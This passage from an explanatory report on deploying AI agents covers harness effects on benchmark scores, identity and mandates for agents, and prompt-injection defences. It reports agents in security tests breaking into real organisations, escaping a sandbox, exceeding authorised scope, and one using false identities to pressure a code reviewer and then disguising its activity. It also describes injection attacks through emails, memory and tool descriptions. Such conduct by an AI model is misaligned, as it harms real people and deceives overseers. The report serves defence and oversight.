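The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in OpenAI's. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than its best result in the standard one.

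The results change when an older model is included. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change of harness for GPT-5.6 Sol, also at maximum reasoning.

| | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning and condenses history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% |

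The better harness added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's. Replacing Sol with Astra, the newer model, added about 49 points in the standard harness and 60 in the better one, and Astra in the standard harness beat Sol in the better one. The gains from the newer model are approximate because the rows use different games, and they are probably too low because Sol's official score in the standard harness was only 7.8%. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%. Newer models raised it to 62.7% in six months.

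OpenAI ran the Sol test itself and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI also says that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available. The standard harness removes that reasoning, so the lost points reflect a poor match between the harness and the model's training.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, varied models and harnesses separately. They ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, and resolving insurance denials on simulated websites. For each kind of task, they split the average score of a run into five parts:

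score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The model effect is a model's average score across all harnesses minus the overall average, and the harness effect is a harness's average score across all models minus the overall average. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular pair scores than those two effects predict. Summing the squares of each part shows how much of the variation in scores it accounts for. On average, the model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

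These shares depend on which models the researchers compare. When Wang and colleagues included all five models on the patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model, but it produced 1.45 times as much when they included only three. A company choosing between two similar models may therefore gain more from a better harness, while one that still uses a much older model may gain more by replacing it. All five models were fairly small and free to download, so the percentages may not hold for leading commercial models.

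The study also shows that, on the calculation and patient-history tasks, the harness mostly affected whether the agent delivered an answer at all. The share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that the agent answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

In a separate experiment, the researchers limited how much text the models could read at once and switched off one feature of a harness at a time. Without summaries of earlier steps, one model's success on the website tasks fell from 44% to 5%, because the history outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 runs. Hiding the tools behind a search function tripled the text the same model processed on the calculation tasks, with no change in its score. The model kept calling the tools directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. No harness was best for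 every model and task.

Dan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on coding, with three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an agent solved a task, and the harness explained 0.3%. Both figures are small because they describe single attempts, which depend mostly on the task's difficulty and chance, whereas the medical study used averages. The ratio between them is more informative. The model explained about nine times as much variation as the harness, compared with five times in the medical study. The agents solved between 84% and 98% of the tasks, which left little room for either to make a difference. The harness had more effect on cost, and one model used twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another.

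Other comparisons suggest that the harness matters more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness designed for software work and 34% in a general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 34 points, more than the 22-point gap between the models in either harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared three harnesses on the general-assistant tasks that Rabanser and colleagues also used, and found gaps of up to 28 points for the same model. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses. On the scientific tasks in *SciWorkBench* (2026), the same change of harness did not consistently help or hurt the four models tested.

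The harness may matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects coding scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% across harnesses, while those for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the Opus scores mix two versions, and the 36-point gap for Astra shows that a strong model can still score much lower in an unsuitable harness.

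Newer models have therefore raised task success more than better harnesses have, though the harness can matter more when the models are of similar ability. None of these experiments tests agent infrastructure, which does not include the harness. Chan and colleagues expect websites with special interfaces for agents to make agents more efficient and reliable, but testing that would require varying the website while keeping the agent the same. No current evidence supports the claim that infrastructure adds more task success than the model.

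### Which makes a harmful act less likely

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge. It let them use the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that went beyond the test, all against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
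|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, but the gap between 21% and 3% is a poor estimate of its size. If the two models were equally likely to act this way and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The runs were not independent, however, because one agent left accounts and material online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

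In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of such behaviour against a real person.

AISI also found causes in its own set-up. Some instructions contained an error that led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the challenge had no permitted solution, though some agents went beyond the test even with correct instructions. The agents also had open internet access, and the test was not monitored as it ran. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. This is evidence that limits can become inadequate when a stronger model arrives, and it is better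 evidence than the coding test.

AISI can't yet determine whether the agent realized its targets were real. The argument about missing context applies to accidents like this one as well as to misuse, because a model can't reliably avoid harming real people if it can't tell them from characters in an exercise.

AISI's case was one of several. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced those breaches to misconfigured tests. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during another test that July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a growing series of such disclosures. The tests involved hacking tasks, and AISI ran its test with the usual filters off, so a company can't use their results to estimate how often its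 booking agent would do something similar.

A limit on the environment can have a larger effect than any difference between these models. Claude Opus 5 contacted code-sharing sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%) of the coding test when the network was open, and could not reach them when it was closed. But a limit stops only the acts it was designed to stop. The company can cap what the booking agent pays, but an agent that writes emails may still mention a confidential trip. Nobody can write a rule that lists every confidential fact in advance, so whether the agent leaks the trip depends largely on the model.

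OpenAI's recent decisions suggest that it doesn't expect surrounding controls to make up for a model's poor behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is the company's most aligned model and that users can delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company then shelved the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A newer model can evidently be worse in this respect. OpenAI would have had less reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back if limits outside the model could reliably contain it.

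A firm limit protects better than the model does against harmful acts that someone has foreseen and can block. The deployer depends on the model to avoid all other harmful acts, so the evidence doesn't show that infrastructure matters more than the model in preventing harm.

### Which limits the damage

A better model can do little to reverse harm an agent has already done. In AISI's most serious case, a human reviewer rejected the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, and GitHub helped remove what the agent had left behind.

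AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warns that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI is now adding finer network limits, live monitoring and stricter checks on its test design. It concludes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

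The model still affects how long damage goes unnoticed. When someone publicly challenged the agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent that reported its own mistakes would have made the investigators' work easier.

Chan and colleagues propose systems for undoing an agent's actions, much as banks reverse fraudulent payments. They acknowledge that nobody can undo a physical injury, and that easy reversals could make developers and users less careful because someone else would bear the cost. If airlines refunded every faulty booking in full, the company's loss would fall from 364,000 euros to nothing. It would then have little financial reason to raise the agent's success rate from 99% to 99.9% per step, and about 910 travellers a month would still get the wrong ticket. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with a deductible, so that those who use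 the agent still pay part of the cost.

No experiment has compared the damage from the same failure with and without such systems. The case for them rests on a few incidents and on the fact that a refund has to come from whoever holds the money. The case that infrastructure improves task success or prevents harmful acts is weaker. The first half of the claim therefore holds for the severity of failures when the harm can be contained or reversed. The model has so far mattered more for consistent success.

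## Giving the agent an identity and a limited mandate

To stop an agent or reverse what it did, people have to know which agent acted, for whom, and with whose permission. Companies often lose this information at the start because the quickest way to connect an agent to a mailbox or payment account is to give it an employee's password.

### Why a shared password hides who acted

Suppose the booking agent logs in to the mail system as the employee who is going to Lisbon. A message with her client's confidential plans reaches a stranger, and the log lists her as the sender. She may have sent it herself, the agent may have misjudged what to include, or text planted in an email may have steered the agent. The log entry would look the same in all three cases, so the company can't tell what happened and she can't prove she didn't send it.

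The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), written by a group within the nonprofit that maintains widely used login standards, ranks this sharing of credentials as the most pressing security threat to AI agents. The group reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in as partners to examine merger documents, and that insurers have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. It gives no names or numbers, and people who build identity systems may tend to rank identity problems first. But *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also describes the practice as common. It warns that sharing credentials is especially harmful in payments and health care, where a firm must be able to show who did something even if that person denies it.

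An agent that uses an employee's password can also reach everything the employee can, whether or not the task requires it. Alarms for unusual activity stop working well, because they are designed for accounts used by one person with fairly steady habits. The company also can't cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

### From registration to retirement

The deployer should first enter the agent in a register, with its purpose, the systems it connects to, and an owner, who is an employee responsible for the agent's access. If the owner leaves, the company has to name another. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of organisations had unknown AI agents running on their systems, although 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security, which has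 a commercial interest in the problem, commissioned the survey, but the gap between the two figures is still a good reason to search for agents instead of asking managers whether they have any.

Next, the company issues the agent its own credential, which it uses to prove its identity to other software. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes an agent that does a job for the business from one that does a task for a particular person. An agent that sorts support tickets for a whole company uses only its own identity. An agent working for one employee also attaches that employee's identity to each request, and it may do only what the company permits both the agent and the employee to do.

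The booking agent may read any employee's calendar, but the employee travelling to Lisbon may read only her own, so the agent can read only hers when working on her task. She may delete her mail, but the agent may not, so it can't delete mail for her. Under the same rule, if she has no right to charge the company card, the agent can't buy anything for her. The company therefore has to give its staff a narrower right, such as ordering travel within the policy, and make the agent's right to pay depend on it.

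The third step is to write the mandate, and the fourth is to issue tokens under it. A token is a digital pass that a program presents with a request. Each token should cover one task and expire soon afterwards. The OpenID Foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations, but its members have seen working systems with tokens that last four months. In that time, the booking agent makes 20,000 bookings worth 8 million euros. Someone who stole a four-month token for the company card could keep spending until the token expired or the company noticed. A token for a single 400-euro payment would limit the loss to 400 euros.

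It is even safer to keep the token away from the agent. A separate program, called a proxy, attaches the token to approved requests as they leave, so the agent can't reveal it even if it follows instructions planted in a web page. Thakker recommends combining such a proxy with short-lived tokens. He warns that a store of passwords on the same machine as the agent offers little protection, and that a "refresh token", which can obtain new tokens after the old ones expire, amounts to a long-lived password.

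If the agent passes work to another agent, it should pass on only the authority the work requires. When the company no longer needs the agent, or suspects something is wrong, it cancels the agent's credential and any tokens still in use. It should be able to do this without disturbing the employee's account or other agents. The Cloud Security Alliance uses the term "retirement debt" for the access that agents keep after their work has ended. A yearly review would be too slow for the booking agent, which could make 60,000 bookings between reviews.

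### What the standards do

Most of this procedure can use standards that existed before AI agents became common, together with some newer extensions.

| Standard | What it does | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets an account holder give a program limited access through a token, without sharing a password | The agent can read the employee's calendar without having her login |
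| Token exchange, an extension of OAuth | Replaces one token with another, which can name both the person and the agent and carry fewer rights | The agent trades its token for one that covers only a flight search |
| SPIFFE | Gives each running program a cryptographic identity, so that it needs no stored password | The mail system can tell the booking agent from the expenses agent |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describe the exact act that a program wants to perform | "Pay this airline 400 euros for this flight" replaces "make payments" |
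| Proof of possession | Ties a token to a secret key, which the program must use with every request | Someone who copies the token from a log can't use it |
| Transaction tokens | Carry the original requester and purpose from one service to the next | The payment service can see that the charge belongs to the Lisbon request |

Deployers who use these standards still have to set sensible limits themselves. NIST points out that a company can move to modern protocols and still grant far too much access. For example, an OAuth token that covers a whole mailbox for a year is valid. Proof of possession prevents a thief from using a stolen token elsewhere, but it doesn't help if an attacker manipulates the agent that holds the key.

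Parts of the AI industry also lag behind. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation wrote that direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key, a fixed string that works for anyone who has it. To avoid storing the key in its agents, a company had to build a gateway to hold it.

### The booking agent's mandate

At a World Bank webinar in November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the bank, listed what every grant of authority should record. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* relays her list, along with three legal terms. Representation is the basis on which someone may act for another person or organisation. A mandate is a defined grant of authority, and delegation passes that authority on where the mandate allows it. For the booking agent, the record could look like this:

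| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The company |
| Grantor | The head of travel, whom the company has authorised to commit its travel budget |
| Actor | The booking agent, under its own registered identity |
| Permitted acts | Read the requesting employee's mail and calendar; search for flights; enter her details; buy one ticket per request; add the trip to her calendar; send her the reference |
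| Limits | Company staff only; fares within the travel policy; approved sellers only |
| Alone or jointly | Alone |
| Validity and status | Twelve months; active until then unless the head of travel withdraws it |
| Right to delegate | Flight searches only, to one further agent, which may not delegate again |

The grantor field matters because the agent can't have more authority than the person who appointed it. If the head of travel may commit money only for the sales department, a mandate she grants for the whole company is invalid outside that department.

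When the employee asks for her day return to Lisbon, the company's systems attach her identity to the task. The agent proves its own identity and receives a token, which it uses in steps 2 to 4 to read her calendar and mail, and it has no access to anyone else's.

Suppose that at step 9 the agent hands the search for earlier departures to a specialised agent that another firm runs. The first agent exchanges its token for a narrower one that permits only a search for flights to Lisbon on Thursday. The second agent needs the cities, the date and the latest arrival time, but not the client's name or the email with the address. If the second agent tries to open the employee's calendar, use the card or pass the search to a third agent, the company's systems refuse.

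The second agent returns the 400-euro flight at seven. At step 17, the booking agent requests permission to pay this airline 400 euros for this ticket. An authorisation server, an ordinary program with fixed rules, checks that the mandate is active, the fare is within the policy, the seller is on the approved list, and the agent hasn't already bought a ticket for this request. It then issues a token that can be used for one payment within five minutes. The company's payment service checks the token, charges the card, and records the employee, the agent, the mandate and the amount.

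The server would have refused the 620-euro ticket. But it would have approved a 400-euro ticket for the wrong Thursday, because that purchase satisfies every field. A wrong name or airport would usually pass too. A mandate limits the authority an agent can misuse, but it does little to help the agent do the task correctly.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its broad access rights for someone who lacks them. Checking the program's identity or token doesn't reveal the problem, because the identity is genuine and the token is valid.

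For example, an employee who can't see the finance director's calendar asks the booking agent, "Get me a flight to wherever the finance director is on Friday." If the agent uses its own right to read every calendar, the ticket reveals the director's destination. The A ∩ P rule prevents this because, while working for the employee, the agent can read only the calendars that the employee is allowed to read.

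The flight search is a harder case because the second agent, which can't pay, can still influence the booking agent, which can. If planted text on a web page leads the second agent to report that only one overpriced seller has seats left, the booking agent may use its own valid authority to buy from that seller. Narrowing the second agent's token doesn't prevent this, because the attack relies only on the answer that agent returns.

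According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST thinks stopping such attacks requires four measures together. Delegation provides a record of whose authority the agent is using, and least privilege keeps that authority to a minimum. Policy separation puts the rules about what the agent may do outside the agent, so persuading the agent doesn't change its permissions. Deterministic access decisions always have the same outcome for the same request, so persuasive wording doesn't affect them.

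In the search example, these measures would block a seller that the company hasn't approved, but not an approved seller offering a bad fare within the policy. Thakker warns that a proxy can itself become a confused deputy if it attaches credentials to any request an agent makes. He told Help Net Security that the proxy therefore needs a list of permitted destinations and a separate identity for each agent.

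### Chains of delegation

When an agent hands a task to just one other agent, the company can still write down in advance what the second agent may do. The OpenID Foundation describes a longer chain, in which a person's request passes through a personal agent and a specialised agent to an outside service's agent. The final service may receive only the last agent's name. Existing token formats don't represent the whole path cleanly, and the transaction tokens that would help are not yet widely used.

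A chain is safe in one respect if each agent can only remove rights. After n handovers, the remaining authority is

R = R₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

where R₀ is what the principal granted and each A is what the company or the previous agent permits the next one to do. No agent in the chain can then do more than the principal allowed. In practice, agents in a chain may have separate rights of their own. If one can read mail and another can make payments, an attacker who impersonates both can do both, although the company never gave this combination to anyone.

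When one agent issues a token to another, the new token must expire no later than the one it came from. Otherwise, if every token lasts five minutes and each agent issues a new one just before its own expires, three handovers would extend five minutes of access to nearly twenty. Cancelling the first token must also cancel every token issued further down the chain.

The formula also assumes a single principal. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an assistant in a group chat with twelve people who have different permissions. If the assistant may do only what every one of the twelve may do, one new employee with few permissions can make it nearly useless. If it may do whatever any of them may do, it can reveal a director's files to that new employee. OAuth was designed for one account holder and one program and has no rule for choosing between these options.

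Narrower rights also do not guarantee that the agents keep to the original purpose. The employee wants to arrive in time for a meeting. The booking agent asks for flights before ten, and the search agent may look for the cheapest of these and return one from an airport three hours away. Both agents have acted within their authority, but the employee misses her meeting. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of the biometrics company iProov has a similar worry about agents that have a valid login but whose specific intent nobody has verified.

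When a delegation chain crosses company boundaries, the airline may receive a correctly signed statement authorizing an agent to spend 400 euros, but it still has to decide whether to trust the signer. A company can enforce its own mandate with its own software, but it can't create this kind of trust alone. The OpenID Foundation proposes published lists of trusted issuers, with signed descriptions of what each one may certify, and offers its own OpenID Federation standard for this.

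### NIST's ten tenets and what the standards lack

NIST began its work on agent identity with a set of questions in February 2026. One was how a company can grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The booking agent raises this problem at step 4, when it searches the employee's mail for the client's address. Nobody knows in advance which message contains the address, so the company has to give the agent access to the whole mailbox or accept that it will sometimes have to ask.

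NIST received around 650 responses. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its digital identity work, said that some respondents wanted new standards for agents, but more wanted to improve existing ones.

NIST's answer so far is the ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). In Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. The tenets also separate what the agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that it can't alter. NIST expects organisations to apply the tenets according to the risk of what their agents do.

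NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet. In its August post, it says that work on credentials tying a consumer's agent to that consumer is at an early stage, so a business may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. It also says there may be no standard for when and how an agent should ask a person for access. The February paper left outside agents from untrusted sources for later, although NIST has since added consumer uses to the project. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and has yet to publish its planned guide with worked examples.

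According to the OpenID Foundation, identity systems have no established way to show that two agents with the same model but different instructions may behave differently, and nobody has settled whether an agent keeps its identity after an update. An update could therefore make the booking agent much less reliable without changing its credential.

### Public identity systems

Private companies can keep their own registers of mandates, but a tax office or licensing authority has to deal with agents acting for anyone. Eichholtzer rated how well existing public systems provide the information such an office would need.

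| Question | Rating |
|---|---|
| Who approved the action? | Strong, through national ID |
| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent the company? | Weak |
| Does this action fall within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

These ratings are one specialist's overview and don't measure particular countries. But they point to a practical problem, because governments have already begun to use agents. Abu Dhabi renews some trade licences and disability cards before they expire, and Ukraine lets citizens request income certificates by chat. A national ID can prove that a woman approved her company's licence renewal, but not that she is authorised to act for the company.

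Finland has a partial answer in Suomi.fi, which lets websites check in real time whether one person may act for another person or an organisation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a group on trust and identity for people and agents in July 2026 with the backing of 54 governments. The group can't issue binding standards and passes its proposals to bodies that can. The World Bank advises governments to start before those standards exist by testing a single transaction, from granting authority to withdrawing it.

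### The privacy objection

A system that can trace an agent's every action to a person can also record much of what that person does. A complete log of the booking agent's steps would show where employees travel, whom they meet and which messages the agent opened for them. The OpenID Foundation wants every log entry to show the link between agent and person. At an industry conference, Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove recommended binding a biometric, such as a face or fingerprint, to the account. This would add a risk, because people can't change a fingerprint after a leak the way they can change a password.

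One answer is to show outsiders only the organisation. A flight-search site needs to know that a real company is responsible for the agent, but not which employee wants to travel. GLEIF, the foundation behind an international system of company identifiers, is developing digital versions of them that could support this. The company would keep a record of which employee the agent was acting for and disclose it only if a dispute required it. This hides the employee's identity from the search site but not from her employer, and it doesn't help a consumer who has no organisation to stand in for them.

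Another answer is to reveal less of the mandate. Some digital credentials let their holder prove a single fact, for example that an agent may spend 400 euros, without showing the rest of the document. The World Bank also recommends keeping a non-digital route to public services for people who can't or don't want to use agents.

How businesses check a mandate also affects privacy. If every airline and shop consults a central service, that service learns where each agent does business. The alternative is a signed credential that the agent carries, which Eichholtzer compared to a sealed letter of authority. A shop can verify the credential without contacting the issuer, so the issuer need not learn about the purchase. But the shop then can't find out whether the principal has since withdrawn the mandate. Credentials that expire after a few minutes reduce this risk, but the agent has to request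 new ones constantly, which shows the issuer when the agent is active, though not where it does business.

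## Limiting what the agent can reach and whose instructions it follows

A mandate limits how much authority an agent has, but a stranger can still use prompt injection to influence what the agent does with that authority. The deployer can make the agent less likely to follow planted instructions, and can limit the harm if it does.

### Why a model can follow a stranger's instructions

Before each step, the harness assembles one long text for the model. It contains the deployer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the results of earlier steps, including any email or web page the agent has opened. The harness can label each part with its source, but the labels are part of the same text. A language model does not keep commands and data apart, unlike a well-written payroll program, whose code never treats an employee's name as a command. Training teaches the model to give the principal's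 words more weight than a web page's, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a flight, and a client's email in her mailbox contains a line asking for her latest messages to be forwarded to an outside address. She would see at once that this isn't her instruction, but the model receives it in the same form as her flight request and may act on it. In its 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic points out that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a target.

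Planted text can also outlast the task if the agent saves it in its memory. Security specialists quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* warn that an agent may act on such an entry weeks later, though so far mostly researchers have demonstrated this.

Even the agent's tools can carry instructions, because the model reads a description of each one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open source components, including servers for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found injected instructions or manipulated tools in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious.

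### Private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out

To leak data through prompt injection, an agent must have access to private data, read content that a stranger could have written, and have some way to send data out. The booking agent meets all three conditions. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of leak, but the employee then has to do more of the work:

| What the company removes | How | What the employee loses |
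|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has no access to mail or calendars | She has to type in the time and address of the meeting |
| Untrusted content | The agent reads only her request and flight data from a trusted supplier, in fixed fields | The agent can't look up the address in a client's email or compare fares on the open web |
| A way to send data out | The agent suggests a flight from a timetable on the company's own systems, and can't send mail or open websites | She has to book and pay |

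An agent can send data out by means other than email. Flight searches and booking forms both send text to whoever runs the website. An agent that can't send mail but can open any web address can therefore still leak the contents of the mailbox.

Some harms don't need all three conditions. An agent that reads a stranger's web page and has a company card can buy the wrong ticket without having seen anything private. Most useful versions of the booking agent also need to meet all three conditions to some degree, so the company has to rely on several partial defences.

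### Training the model and filtering what it reads

Developers train models to recognise and ignore planted instructions. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also trains them to keep completing legitimate tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which are hidden in third-party content, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment and don't give the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

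Training works best against attacks that resemble those the developer has collected. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times, so its size is a poor measure of how much the model has learned to resist.

Filters are separate programs that check text going into or out of the model. Anthropic uses "probes" to inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In some products, a classifier also blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a related Microsoft technique, called spotlighting, that sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the model's input.

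Some filters block far more attacks than others. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Even a good filter is likely to miss planted text that doesn't look like an instruction. For example, an email falsely stating that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday looks like ordinary business mail, and the agent would book the wrong day.

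### How often attacks still succeed

The table gives either the chance that at least one attack succeeds within the allowed attempts or the number of test scenarios in which at least one succeeded. Gray Swan, a security firm, developed the first two tests with the UK's AISI, its US counterpart and several AI developers. The other three come from Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 5 ran with extended reasoning in all five tests.

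| Test | Attempts per scenario | Did the attackers adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | No, the attacks were fixed | Opus 5: 2.0%; Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | No, the attacks were fixed | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| Coding | 200 | Yes, but against earlier models | Opus 5: 13 of 40 scenarios; 4 of 40 with probes |
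| Operating a computer screen | 200 | Yes | Opus 5: 1 of 14, with or without probes |
| Browsing | 10 | Yes, professional attackers | Opus 5: 11 of 129; none with probes and classifier |

Opus 5 and Astra can't be compared directly because they faced different sets of attacks, and the choice of set can affect the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate, for example, was 20.0% on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its competitors' public services, which may have included such safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that developers each used their own methods to test resistance to attacks and that nobody independently verified the results. A shared set of attacks solves part of that problem, though developers still choose which results to publish.

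Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but it also reports that the newer model is more likely to follow malicious instructions in one respect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test, mostly when it operated a graphical screen. A company that switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose some protection.

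The Decoder reported the browsing result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also cites OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. By the 3/n rule, finding no failures in 129 scenarios supports only the claim that fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios are vulnerable.

Both the model and its safeguards made a large difference in these tests. In the browsing test, attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the older Opus 4.8 alone, but in 0.08% after Anthropic added its probes and classifier. In the coding test, replacing the model helped more than adding probes to the old one. Attackers succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8 with them.

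Small success rates add up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If planted text appeared in a fifth of the booking agent's 5,000 monthly bookings, the agent would face 1,000 attempts a month.

Some tasks are evidently much easier to attack than others, so an average success rate overstates the risk for most tasks and understates it for a few. If every attempt had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once in about 27 of the 40 coding scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only 13. In the computer-screen test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from a single scenario. Anthropic says real attackers seldom get 200 attempts at the same target, because they don't know how it is set up and repeated attempts increase the risk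 of detection. But a planted text that works against one company's booking agent may work against every company that uses the same agent.

### Least privilege, sandboxes and network limits

Least privilege applies to tools as well as credentials. If the booking agent's mail tool can't delete messages, planted text can't make the agent empty the mailbox. The limits can also vary by task. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent, a system that derives a minimal set of permissions from the user's request before the agent starts.

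This also protects against mistakes that involve no attacker. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even when the model was told when to ask for approval, its rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3%. OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard, so the rate in everyday use should be lower.

Least privilege does not stop an agent from misusing the access its task requires. The booking agent has to read mail and send at least one message, so if it is hijacked, it can leak what it has read.

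A sandbox controls which files and networks the agent can access, whatever tools it tries to use. The company could run the booking agent in an environment that holds only the current task's files and connects only to the mail server, the payment service and a list of travel websites. If the agent followed a planted instruction to contact any other address, the sandbox would block the connection.

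Data can leak through any destination that an agent is still allowed to reach. According to a post by SuperAlign, researchers at PromptArmor got private data out of Anthropic's Cowork product through a connection that its sandbox permitted.

A sandbox may also be less closed than its operator believes. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search and found it only after discovering that more test runs had been online. Even a correctly configured sandbox can fail. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that OpenAI models left an isolated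 environment through a previously unknown software flaw before breaking into Hugging Face.

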